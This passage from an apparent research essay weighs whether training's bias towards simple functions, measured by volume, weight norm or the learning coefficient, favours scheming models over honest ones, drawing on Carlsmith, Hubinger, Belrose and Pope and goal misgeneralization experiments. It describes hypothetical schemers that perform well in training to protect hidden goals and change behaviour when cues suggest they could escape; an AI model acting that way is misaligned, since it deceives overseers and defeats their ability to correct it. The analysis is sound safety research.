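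With $\sigma_w = 1$, the networks generalized well when the target function was simple, and the function they learned most often was typically simpler than the target. With $\sigma_w = 8$, they tended to learn functions more complex than the target and generalized much worse. Both networks failed on very complex targets.

The difference is surprisingly large, because even at $\sigma_w = 8$ the simplest functions are about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, then together they have probability proportional to

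$$2^K \cdot 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. The researchers measured roughly this at $\sigma_w = 1$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, functions of complexity 100 are together about 500 times as likely as functions of complexity 10. So even if each simple function is vastly more likely than each complex one, a network can still end up computing a complex function.

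### Predicting trained networks from random ones

Mingard and colleagues then used the prior to predict what SGD would learn. If training picked functions in proportion to their share of weight space, the probability of ending at complexity $K$ after fitting $m$ examples would be roughly

$$P(K \mid \text{data}) \propto P(K)\,\big(1-\varepsilon(K)\big)^m.$$

The first factor is the probability that a random network has complexity $K$. The second is the chance that a function of that complexity, with error rate $\varepsilon(K)$, fits all $m$ examples. The researchers averaged it over the five most accurate functions at each complexity level. Neither factor involves training.

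The prediction matched the main pattern in the trained networks for three target functions, several training set sizes and both values of $\sigma_w$. This is good evidence for the volume account in small networks. But the formula predicts only how complex the learned function will be, not which of the many functions at that complexity the network will learn. Hubinger's candidates may be very close in complexity, so his argument needs a prediction of which one the network will learn.

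Mingard and colleagues make a similar distinction. They aim to explain why large networks generalize at all, not what makes one good network better than another. They also suspect that much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimizer adds.

### What weight scale does in different architectures

Raising $\sigma_w$ from 1 to 8 multiplies the norm of the starting weights by eight. In tanh networks, a larger norm therefore goes with more complex functions. In ReLU networks, the prior over functions barely changes, just as rescaling all the weights of a classifier without biases leaves its decisions unchanged.

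Norm also explains little of the difference in simplicity among random networks drawn at the same scale. The networks in this experiment have about 15,000 weights, so chance variations in individual weights nearly cancel, and the norm typically varies by less than 1% between networks. Yet the functions they compute range from very simple to highly irregular. A smaller norm therefore doesn't explain why simple functions occupy so much of weight space.

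Teney and colleagues measured how weight scale affects a wider range of random networks:

| Network | Effect of larger weights on complexity |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Almost none |
| GELU, Swish or SELU (smoother relatives of ReLU) | Slight increase |
| Tanh, Gaussian or sine | Large increase |
| Any of these with layer normalization | Almost none |
| ReLU, with some internal values multiplied together | Increase |

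Width did not affect complexity, and residual connections kept it low at any depth. The researchers also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. With random weights, this network produced functions that looked like white noise, and it was useless in practice.

In a transformer, attention raises complexity by multiplying internal values, while layer normalization and residual connections hold it down. Teney and colleagues gave untrained copies of GPT-2 one random token each and had them generate 100 more. The sequences were fairly repetitive, and they became more complex when the researchers increased the adjustable scale that follows each normalization. So scale can matter in a transformer, but mostly at particular points. A total norm combines those few scales with millions of weights whose size may hardly affect the function.

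### Smooth functions or short programs?

Two of Teney and colleagues' experiments on trained networks help show what kind of simplicity the bias favours. In one, a network received a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15 and had to decide whether the remainder when their sum was divided by $M$ fell in the lower half of the possible range. The researchers used $M = 10$, 7 and 4. A smaller $M$ makes the answer switch more often as the sum rises.

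An ordinary ReLU network generalized only for $M = 10$. It could fit the training data for the other two versions but failed on new lists. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, some networks learned all three versions once the researchers multiplied the units' inputs by a suitable constant. The harder versions needed a larger constant.

A program for $M = 4$ is no longer than a program for $M = 10$, since only one number changes. The ReLU network's preference therefore followed frequency rather than program length. This is a problem for arguments that use the volume account to claim that training favours goals with short descriptions.

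The other experiment supports weight scale as a proxy, at least in some architectures. The training images showed a handwritten digit next to a band of colour, and both the digit and the colour's intensity predicted the right answer. When the constant was small, networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units relied on the colour. They recognised the digit best at an intermediate value and less well above it. Both rules fit the training data, as in Hubinger's example of colours and shapes, and a smaller scale of the units' inputs favoured the simpler rule.

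### Does gradient descent sample by volume?

All this matters for training only if gradient descent finds functions roughly in proportion to their volume. In theory it could, by sampling weights from the Bayesian posterior, which gives each set of weights its prior probability, adjusted for how well it fits the data. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would do this if its random noise were equally strong in every direction and everywhere in weight space. Real gradient noise doesn't meet that condition.

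*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) nevertheless found that, for a range of architectures and datasets, the probability that SGD found a function correlated closely with an estimate of the probability that random weights that fit the training data would compute it. Smaller differences between the two probabilities remained, and they depended on the training settings.

A cruder test replaces gradient descent with guessing. A program draws random weights until a network fits the training data, and researchers compare that network with one trained by SGD. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues reported in 2023 that the two generalize about equally well, and named this the volume hypothesis.

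Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced that result to the starting weights. They used 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When every weight started between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, SGD got 83.6% of new images right and guessing got 82.8%. With a standard choice of starting weights, SGD reached 96.3% while guessing stayed about the same. Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss almost vanishes as soon as the network fits the images, and SGD stops improving the network.

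SGD also improved almost every network that guessing had found, even though those networks already fit the data perfectly. Making the networks wider helped SGD but not guessing. Making them deeper hurt guessing, and SGD either got worse too or stayed the same.

In this experiment's ReLU networks, the size of the weights doesn't affect which functions occupy most of weight space, but it strongly affects which function SGD finds. Someone relying on the volume account alone would expect weight size not to matter here.

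### More data and larger networks

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied training sets of up to 600 images, far more than sixteen and too many to find fitting networks by guessing. They used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many networks with a given test accuracy fit the training images. For the simplest of their three architectures, the table compares the most common test accuracy among all perfectly fitting networks with the accuracy that gradient descent reached.

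| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap in percentage points shrank as the data grew, and Pakman and colleagues suggest that this reconciles the earlier findings. Yang and colleagues, using larger training sets, had found that typical fitting networks often match or beat well-tuned SGD. But the relative gap grew on the digits, where random networks made 1.7 times as many mistakes as trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On the clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

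Every weight in these networks was either −1 or 1, so all networks of a given architecture had the same norm. A typical random network that fits 600 digits classifies 75% of new ones correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes. Even without small weights, the architecture can evidently favour functions that generalize, and gradient descent can add another preference that is also unrelated to norm.

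Mathematical results are also mixed. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues study networks that must recover a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements. They prove that as the network gets wider, guessing becomes no better than drawing a single random network and ignoring the data, whereas gradient descent is known to generalize well. They also prove that for linear networks with suitably normalized weights, guessing becomes perfect as the network gets deeper.

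Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a more general result in favour of volume. Suppose a small ReLU network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can explain the data. Pick weights uniformly from all those, within a fixed range, that let a larger network of width $W$ and depth $D$ fit $n$ examples. Up to logarithmic factors, the chance of an error on a new example is then at most about

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}.$$

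For a network of width 1,000 and depth 10 that contains a solution of width 10 and depth 3, the numerator of this fraction is 300,000, although the large network has about nine million weights. The proof turns johnswentworth's argument about free parameters into a theorem. Here, a function is simple if a small network can implement it, which is closer to Carlsmith's parameter simplicity than to having a short program.

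### Equal accuracy, different networks

Most of these studies compare accuracy on new data, but Hubinger's candidates would score equally well on that measure. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks sampled by volume with networks trained with AdamW, all of which generalize well on modular arithmetic. After both kinds had memorized new data with wrong answers, the sampled networks still got about 95% of the original test questions right, and the AdamW networks about 75%. The sampled networks' weight matrices also had a higher effective rank. AdamW had therefore produced networks that were not typical of weight space, in a way that test accuracy didn't show.

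Pakman and colleagues also object that "functions that generalize fill more volume" can't be a basic fact about weight space, because whether a function generalizes depends on the test data as well as the network. They prefer to start from the claim that simple functions fill more volume, and treat good generalization as a consequence when the data are simple. This fits the simplicity argument better, but only if researchers measure simplicity separately from volume. Otherwise the claim uses what Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity.

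### The volume around a trained network

Nobody can find a language model by guessing weights at random, so Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from the trained weights. They move in a random direction until the network's predictions differ from the original ones by more than a set amount, usually 0.01 nats on average. They repeat this for many directions and use the distances $r$ to estimate the volume of the region where predictions stay within that limit. In $N$ dimensions the volume is proportional to the average of $r^N$, so a few unusually long directions dominate it. A plain random sample nearly always misses them, which makes the estimate far too small. To reduce this error, the researchers sample flatter directions more often, using records that the Adam optimizer already keeps.

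They estimate the chance of drawing the language model Pythia 31M from the distribution of its starting weights as one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, which corresponds to a description of about 1.2 billion bits. Writing out its 31 million weights at 32 bits each would take only about a billion bits, so the true volume is probably much larger than the estimate.

Comparisons between networks may be more reliable than the absolute figures. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters, and trained one to do badly on held-out images. Both fit the ordinary training images and behaved alike on them, but the "poisoned" network had a smaller volume, as the volume account predicts. The researchers could detect this using only the ordinary training images. They hope such estimates could eventually help detect scheming. However, the poisoned network had to learn a lot of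 extra behaviour, so the difference in volume may be much larger here than between two models that differ only in their goals.

Scherlis and Belrose doubt that training reaches solutions with probability exactly proportional to their volume. They find it more plausible that volume determines which low-loss region training reaches, while the optimizer determines where in that region it stops. They also suggest that Adam partly undoes the architecture's bias, because its weight updates are closer to moving directly between functions. Evidence from plain SGD may therefore overstate the effect of volume on language models, which developers train with Adam or similar optimizers.

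### A bound based on functions

The function-based bound that Zhang and Louis found so much steadier than path norm also comes from the prior. Let $P(S)$ be the probability that random weights give the right answer on all $n$ training examples. The bound then has roughly the form

$$\text{error on new data} \lesssim \frac{-\ln P(S)}{n}.$$

The bound on the error is low when functions that fit the data fill a relatively large part of weight space. For example, if random weights fit 10,000 labels with probability $e^{-1000}$, the error should be at most about 10%.

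For ResNet-50, the bound correctly ranked handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs by difficulty, and it fell with more data at about the right rate for each. It also rose steadily as the researchers mislabelled more of the training images. This supports the view that volume is related to generalization. But Zhang and Louis calculate $P(S)$ with an approximation that leaves out feature learning. The bound also doesn't depend on the optimizer or the final weights, so two models with the same architecture that fit the same data with different goals would get the same bound.

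### The learning coefficient

The learning coefficient that Urdshals and colleagues estimated for the Pythia models has a precise definition. Let $V(c)$ be the volume of the region around a solution where the loss is within $c$ of its minimum. As $c$ approaches zero,

$$V(c) \sim c^{\lambda},$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. It comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. A solution with a low coefficient keeps more of its volume as the tolerance tightens. Under Bayesian sampling, more data has the same effect as a tighter tolerance, so solutions with low coefficients gain an advantage as the dataset grows.

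For a single weight with loss $w^2$, the loss stays below $c$ while $w$ is between $-\sqrt c$ and $\sqrt c$. This interval has length $2c^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With $N$ weights and a loss that curves upward in every direction, the region where the loss stays below $c$ is an ellipsoid with volume proportional to $c^{N/2}$, so $\lambda = N/2$.

In a regular model, different weights always give different predictions, and every small change to the weights shows up in those predictions. With plenty of data, each weight adds roughly the same number of bits to the description, so description length and the learning coefficient both amount to counting parameters.

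Neural networks aren't regular. Rescaling a ReLU unit changes the weights without changing the function, and a weight that has no effect adds nothing to $\lambda$. A weight whose loss grows as $w^4$ adds 1/4 instead of 1/2. So $\lambda$ can be far below half the parameter count, and it can rank functions differently than description length does.

An artificial model with one weight shows how. Let $h$ be a long table of random numbers with an average square of 1, built into the architecture, and let the model compute

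$$f_w(x) = (1 - w^3)\,h(x).$$

At $w = 1$ the model always outputs zero, which is about as simple as a function can be, and at $w = 0$ it computes the whole random table. Near $w = 0$ the squared error from a small change in $w$ is $w^6$, which gives $\lambda = 1/6$. Near $w = 1$ it is about $9(w-1)^2$, which gives $\lambda = 1/2$. If we allow a squared error of up to one in a million, the random table occupies an interval of length 0.2 and the zero function one of about 0.0007. The random table therefore has the lower $\lambda$ and about 300 times the volume, even though its description is longer.

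A defender of description length can correctly reply that the table is already in the architecture, so pointing to it takes few bits. Urdshals and colleagues' two-part code generalizes this by giving short descriptions to whatever fills a large volume of weight space. Volume and description length then agree, but only because the architecture serves as the programming language for the descriptions. A goal with a short description in English or Python may not have a short one in that language.

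Scherlis and Belrose have a different reservation, which is that the coefficient describes only how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance approaches zero. Two networks with the same coefficient can therefore have very different volumes at any tolerance that matters in practice. When they varied the tolerance for Pythia 31M, they found that the volume scaled with an exponent of about half the parameter count, as in a regular model, although direct estimates of the learning coefficient are lower. They suspect the discrepancy arises because they measured changes in predictions instead of loss, or because their Gaussian prior cuts off the flat directions. Their sampling method may also contribute, since almost any random direction in 31 million dimensions mixes steep and flat directions, and the steep ones limit how far one can move before exceeding the tolerance.

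## From a simple network to a simple goal

Even if one of these measures tracks simplicity and training favours networks that score low on it, the argument for scheming still depends on two inferences, from simple models to simple goals and from simple goals to unintended ones. Both concern the goal, which may be a tiny part of a large model.

### How much of a model the goal takes up

Carlsmith tries to limit how much a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. He starts with the number of parameters it takes to represent a human concept. Take a model with a trillion parameters, and suppose that at most 1% of them represent concepts as complex as honesty. If the model has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes on average at most

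$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{12}}{10{,}000} = 10^6$$

parameters. He considers this a conservative estimate, since an unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words. If the simplest goal that motivates scheming took a single parameter, leaving honesty out of the goal would save 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model.

Even that favors the schemer far too much, because the schemer needs the concept of honesty too. The comparison should count only the extra parameters needed to turn a concept into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may well take more parameters to represent, but it isn't clear that a model with both concepts needs more parameters to aim at one than at the other, since "go for that" is equally short in both cases.

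Some concepts might still take longer to point to, as in his picture of a numbered database. Suppose the model has $2^{50}$ concepts that could serve as goals, or about $10^{15}$. Each can have its own 50-bit string, so a reasonably efficient code needs no more than about 50 bits on average. If the simplest honest goal has a pointer of average length, and each bit takes one parameter, a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model's parameters.

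Carlsmith offers this as an intuition pump and expects the details to get tricky, for instance because the intended goal might combine many concepts. But even if that goal took 20 pointers, a goal that took one would use only about 1,000 fewer parameters, or a billionth of the model.

The intended goal may also be simpler than "act in accordance with human values", such as something like getting gold coins on the current episode. Carlsmith notes that Hubinger and coauthors judged the goal of minimizing next-token prediction error to be about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. This is partly why Hubinger worries less about scheming in pretraining.

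### Fifty bits in a trillion

Musat's formula gives a rough estimate of how much 50 bits would change the weight norm. For a program of a trillion bits, the formula's leading term is about 25 billion non-zero weights of the smallest allowed size, and adding 50 bits adds about 1.2 weights. So switching from the schemer's goal to the honest one would raise the smallest squared norm by roughly one part in 20 billion.

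The theorem isn't nearly precise enough to support that figure. Musat's construction stores a trillion-bit program in about 54 billion non-zero weights, more than twice the leading term of about 25 billion. His proof in the other direction, which turns a network into a program, leaves a constant number of bits per weight unspecified. Changing that constant by one bit changes the program's length by about 25 billion bits, or 500 million times the difference between the two goals. So the theorem would still hold if the schemer needed the larger norm. Even Carlsmith's million parameters, at one bit each, would add only about 24,000 weights to the 25 billion.

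The difference would also be impossible to measure by comparing two trained models, because an ordinary 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits and this difference would first appear around the eleventh. The gap between the two codes for the MNIST labels shows that the rival measures are no better at this scale.

But the simplicity argument doesn't require that researchers can detect the difference, only that training responds to it.

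### Could so small a difference decide the outcome?

Whether a slightly simpler goal matters depends on how simplicity affects training. If a simpler goal helps by freeing parameters for other uses, then saving 50 parameters in a trillion will hardly improve the score. But suppose training picks models with probability proportional to $2^{-\text{length}}$. Everything the candidates have in common then cancels, so it doesn't matter how small a part of the model the goal is, and a saving of 50 bits makes the schemer $2^{50}$ (about a million billion) times as likely. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to have roughly this kind of selection in mind.

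This huge factor applies only if the candidates perform almost exactly equally well. Fifty bits is about 35 nats, and in Bayesian sampling the loss adds up over all the training examples. With a billion examples, a schemer that did worse by 35 billionths of a nat per example would lose its entire advantage. If the honest model did worse by that much instead, it would be 100 bits behind rather than 50. Hubinger's argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption of equal performance.

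The safety researcher Alex Turner objected to this kind of reasoning, arguing that training doesn't push loss that close to its minimum. Developers often stop training early. A network that learns from a larger network's outputs can also reach a much lower loss than one of the same size trained from scratch, so ordinary training must miss better solutions. Hubinger replied that he isn't assuming training finds the lowest loss. He holds performance fixed at the level he expects of powerful models, then asks which algorithm reaches that level most easily. This simplification is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether a 50-bit preference remains when performance varies too.

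Weight decay raises a similar issue. At the ideal penalty in Musat's compression result, each non-zero weight adds about 40 to the objective for a trillion-bit program. The honest goal's 1.2 extra weights would add about 48, close to the original 50 bits. A training process that found the exact minimum could respond to this difference if the two smallest norms were in the expected order. But when two mechanisms in the grokking experiments were closely matched, training took ten million passes through the data before one dominated.

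Preferring a small norm also favors simplicity less strongly than a universal prior does. Musat points out that one can't define a probability distribution over all functions by making each function's probability fall exponentially with its smallest squared norm. The number of programs of length $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, while the penalty in the exponent grows only as $K/\log K$, so the total is infinite however steep the penalty.

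So 50 bits could decide the outcome if training sampled models almost perfectly by program length. The evidence for sampling by volume comes from small networks and is much too coarse to show that training does this.

### Hydrogen and other unlikely goals

Strong selection for simplicity also has a strange implication for schemers' goals. If a few bits of simplicity are enough to decide which goal training selects, and the path of training doesn't matter, a model should end up with the simplest long-term goal there is. Carlsmith imagines that this goal is "maximize hydrogen". A model trained only to collect gold coins would then have that goal, even if hydrogen had never come up in training.

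He is sceptical of this, partly because he doubts that one can ignore the path training takes. The usual stories about schemers involve goals closer to the training task, such as getting gold things for all time. If training makes familiar concepts easier to pursue, as a defender could argue, it would also make the intended goal and reward itself simpler, since both are among the most familiar concepts. A schemer's goal might still be the simplest, but by a smaller margin.

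Steven Byrnes suggested a different prediction in a comment on Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness". If nothing specifies the rest, the goal will be whatever happens to be in memory. In terms of volume, the bits of a schemer's pointer to its goal can vary freely, as long as most settings give a goal that motivates scheming. Byrnes concludes that the simplicity and counting arguments are two versions of the same argument. His version doesn't predict that every schemer wants hydrogen, but it still predicts goals with no particular connection to training.

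Simplicity selection also conflicts with a common account of scheming, in which a model behaves well to protect its present goal from further training. If training keeps changing that goal into a simpler one, scheming won't protect it. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger answered that the model could reason that it may be the model that the inductive biases favour, in which case it should also make sure its loss is low. Carlsmith doesn't see why a model would think the biases favour it if it could tell that its goal wasn't the simplest.

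One explanation of why a bias towards simplicity helps networks predict is that patterns in the world tend to be simple. Carlsmith points out that this doesn't carry over easily to goals, because there is no true goal for the model to discover. Weight decay shrinks every weight, including any that encode a goal, so the bias could still apply to goals as a side effect. But a network's success at predicting the world isn't evidence that the bias applies to goals.

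### Deducing good behaviour or storing it

Hubinger assumes in his sum that a schemer's extra reasoning takes only computing time. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in a reply to Carlsmith that this reasoning also uses parameters. A schemer has an internal goal, works out that doing well in training would serve it, works out how to do well, and then does so. An honest model can skip the first two steps. Each step needs circuits, and circuits constrain the weights, so fewer settings of the weights produce a schemer than an honest model.

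Pope compared schemers to an image generator that draws a llama in its early layers and deletes it before drawing the requested picture. Far more parameter settings give a generator without a llama, because its early layers can then do almost anything that doesn't spoil the final picture. A careless count would miss this and suggest that most generators contain a llama, because there are so many llamas they could draw. Pope concluded that counting parameter settings favours honest models.

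He also expects networks to favour short computations in parallel over long ones in series. Suppose a network has ten layers and a task takes four steps, each of which takes one layer. If the steps have to happen in order, there are 210 ways to place them. If they form two independent chains of two steps, there are $45^2 = 2{,}025$ ways, because where one chain is placed doesn't restrict the other. A long chain of reasoning about training would be at a disadvantage for the same reason.

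Hubinger thought Pope had misdescribed the comparison. Working out how to do well in training is hard for every candidate model. A model that aims directly at doing well needs a stored specification of what that means, whereas a schemer can deduce it from its goal and its knowledge of the world. A schemer might therefore need to store less to produce the same behaviour. Hubinger was unsure which of these two models was simpler, but thought both were probably simpler than a model with the intended goal.

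Their disagreement depends on how much machinery a schemer can reuse. If the model's internal state has 10,000 numbers, one additional hidden unit that reads and writes all of them has 20,000 weights, 400 times the largest saving in Carlsmith's pointer estimate. But a capable model may already have general planning machinery that a schemer could use for its reasoning without any new units. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning could plausibly take extra parameters, and in his reply to Belrose and Pope he said the extra reasoning mattered more to him than the simpler goal.

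Belrose and Pope add that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. But a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues reveal that it could escape. This is a real problem for arguments that infer simple goals from smoothness, but it doesn't rule out scheming. Language models learn, for example, that adding "not" to a question often reverses the right answer, even though it is a small change to the input. However, training rewards models for learning this, and it doesn't reward a schemer for its eventual switch.

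The verdict changes with the measure:

| Measure of simplicity | Saving from a simpler goal | Effect of the extra reasoning | Which model it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | Perhaps 50 bits | Little, if the program already contains a planner | The schemer, slightly |
| Parameters, one pass through separate layers | Perhaps 50 parameters | New weights for each new step | The honest model, unless the schemer reuses existing circuits |
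| Parameters, looped network | Perhaps 50 parameters | Little, since the same weights run again | The schemer, slightly |
| Computing time | None | More steps | The honest model |
| Smoothness | None that is obvious | A sudden change of behaviour | Probably the honest model |

Weight norm doesn't have a row of its own because what it measures depends on the architecture. In a wide two-layer network it measures something like smoothness, while in Musat's looped networks it tracks program length. Someone could therefore accept weight norm as a perfect proxy for simplicity and still not know which of the two models it favours.

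### The argument for overfitting

Belrose and Pope's main objection is that arguments for scheming would also have predicted that neural networks can't generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so there are about $10^{430{,}100{,}828}$ functions from problems to answers. About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ of them fit the training problems, and nearly all of those are useless on other problems. If training had picked one of those at random, the network would almost certainly have failed on new problems, but it generalized.

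They make a similar parody of the simplicity argument. A network that overfits can do something very simple outside its training set, such as always giving the same answer, while a network that generalizes has to do something complicated there. By this reasoning, overfitting should be simpler, and training should prefer it.

The parody of the simplicity argument doesn't work. Carlsmith replied that it doesn't seem simple to fit the training data and then switch to a completely different function everywhere else. In the addition example, a program that did this would have to store the 992 answers, which takes about 14,000 bits, and also recognise the problems they belong to, while a program that adds takes one short line. But a schemer pursues the same goal in training and afterwards, so it can change its behaviour without storing its training data as a list of exceptions or adding a second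 function to the program.

Hubinger answered the counting parody by arguing that one should count algorithms or settings of the weights, not functions. One commenter illustrated this with a network that has a megabyte of memory, or eight million bits. If a lookup table for the training data fills half the memory, the other half can hold anything, which gives $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$ networks. If an algorithm solves the task in one kilobyte, the remaining memory allows $2^{7{,}992{,}000}$ networks. By this count, networks that generalize are far more common than networks that memorize.

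The commenter added a qualification that matters more for scheming. The free memory only has to avoid interfering during training. If a simple test can distinguish training from deployment, the network can use that memory to do something different later, and the count gives no strong reason to expect that it won't. So the reply from volume explains why networks learn to add, but it doesn't show that they will behave well in situations they can recognise as new.

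Belrose also objected that nobody had counted the weight settings that lead to scheming. The claim that more weight settings lead to scheming than don't is empirical and could easily be false, even though there may plausibly be more goals that lead to scheming than goals that don't. Hubinger agreed that researchers don't understand weight space well enough to do the count effectively.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares this problem to a paradox about drawing a random line across a circle. The chance that the line is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if you pick its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a random distance along a random radius, and 1/4 if you pick its midpoint at random. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone says how the line is chosen. A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare in almost any reasonable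 space of goals. The author replied that few of the possible genomes for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs.

Carlsmith defended a looser form of the counting argument that assumes no particular inductive bias. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without knowing his tastes, you should think it fairly likely that he ate Chinese food. Learning that he preferred golf to the city's thousand cinemas wouldn't much change that estimate. Similarly, the failure of the counting argument for overfitting needn't make scheming unlikely.

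This seems like the right way to reason from ignorance, but it makes the argument easy to overturn. Carlsmith agrees that good evidence about which goals training favors would quickly outweigh the count. Weight norm also doesn't support his version, because that version makes no claim about simplicity.

### A model without a goal slot

All these comparisons assume that a model's goal is a separate part that one could replace without changing anything else. Belrose and Pope reject this assumption. They think a goal is a summary of patterns in a system's behaviour, and that training produces a collection of habits that different situations trigger. A fully general planner with a replaceable goal would have to keep information that is useless for its current task, so they expect training to produce something more specialized.

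They also argue that a simple internal objective needn't become the goal of the whole system. A hospital planner might use a language model to propose surgical plans and a classifier to pick the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Given an enormous number of proposals, the planner might select one that tells staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It probably wouldn't blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery. The selected plan would exploit the classifier's errors rather than pursue fewer lawsuits by every available means.

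If they are right, the step from simple models to simple goals has no clear meaning, because a model has no separate goal whose complexity could be added to the rest. Carlsmith thinks they go too far. People buy a flight to New York because they want to go there, and they explicitly represent that aim. A model that plans this way would have a goal in a fairly ordinary sense. But he agrees that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if models have goals only as a summary of their behaviour.

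Even if the goal is a separate part of the model, a simpler model needn't have a simpler goal. If one model needs 1,000 fewer parameters than another to store its knowledge of chemistry and 50 more to specify its goal, it is the simpler model but has the more complex goal. The inference from a simpler model to a simpler goal holds only when everything else is equal, and real training runs vary in much more than the goal.

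### Which goal do trained agents learn?

Goal misgeneralization experiments allow a more direct test, because researchers can choose two goals that agree in training and see which one an agent learns. In CoinRun, the agent learned to run right instead of going for the coin. Langosco and colleagues, who reported the result in 2022, suggested a bias towards simplicity as the main explanation, but they did not measure it. Moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. As a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay noted, a huge number of bizarre policies would also have fitted those few levels, yet the agent learned to go for the coin. That looks more like a preference for simple policies than a random choice among all that fit, and here the preference favoured the intended goal.

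*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) measured complexity in a similar task. An agent, the mouse, moves around an 11-by-11 grid and gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The agent typically went through three stages. At first it moved up or left at random. Then it headed for the top-left corner, picking up the cheese if it could on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was.

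The researchers estimated the learning coefficient at each stage in 25 runs. The estimates averaged 28 for moving up or left, 126 for seeking the corner and 329 for seeking the cheese. So the unintended goal, the corner, was simpler than the intended one, the cheese, on a measure that doesn't just reflect the researchers' intuitions. This is the best support here for the last step in the argument.

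But simplicity didn't determine where training ended. Corner-seeking earns less reward when the cheese is elsewhere, and with enough training the agents gave it up. Elliott and colleagues prove a version of this trade-off for an idealized Bayesian learner. After $n$ episodes, the learner can prefer the simpler policy if

$$\delta\lambda > \frac{n}{\log n}\,\delta G,$$

where $\delta\lambda$ is the difference in learning coefficients and $\delta G$ is how much more reward the complex policy earns. With the measured difference of about 203, corner-seeking can win after 10,000 episodes if it earns up to about 0.19 less per episode, where the maximum reward is 1. After a million episodes, it can afford to earn only about 0.003 less. Nobody has worked out exactly how this learner relates to gradient descent, so the figures are only illustrative.

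A schemer would earn as much reward as an honest model, so more training wouldn't remove it in this way. The closest case in the gridworld is when the cheese is always in the corner. Both goals then earn full reward, and the agent learns to seek the corner. That fits a preference for the simpler goal, but the figures of 126 and 329 don't carry over to this case, because the learning coefficient depends on the training levels as well as the network. Without training levels that have the cheese elsewhere, weight changes that affect only those levels no longer reduce reward, so both coefficients could fall.

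The same experiment is evidence against inferring a simple goal from a simple network. During the last stage, the learning coefficient gradually fell while the agent's behaviour hardly changed. Training had produced a simpler way of pursuing the same goal. The coefficient also had a standard deviation of 85 across networks at that stage, whereas a difference of 50 bits at a million episodes corresponds to a difference of only about 2.5 in the coefficient. The measure can separate corner-seeking from cheese-seeking on average, but this variation would hide a difference between goals as small as the one in Carlsmith's estimate.

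In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025) changed how often agents saw levels that distinguish the two goals, reaching the corner and reaching the cheese. Their method uses an adversary that looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. When only 1% of the underlying levels distinguished the goals, agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned the wrong one. Agents trained against the adversary learned the right one, because in most cases the adversary chose distinguishing levels far more often. Evidently, a modest amount of the right data was enough to overcome a preference for the simpler goal. Developers can't use this method directly against a schemer that behaves perfectly on every level the adversary can produce.

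Elliott and colleagues suggest one way an unintended goal could be simpler in a more capable agent. An agent trained in many environments could learn a separate strategy for each, but gaining resources and control is useful in most of them, so a general policy of doing so might be simpler than all the separate strategies together. Their gridworld doesn't test this. If it is right, though, the saving could be much larger than 50 bits, because the general policy would replace many behaviours rather than one pointer.

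### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Training a language model also selects among rules that fit the training data equally well. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws, and it went on to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The training examples fit a narrow rule, "write insecure code", as well as a broad one, "be malicious". In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues found the same kind of spread in many other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models, and they attribute it to features inside the model that represent personas.

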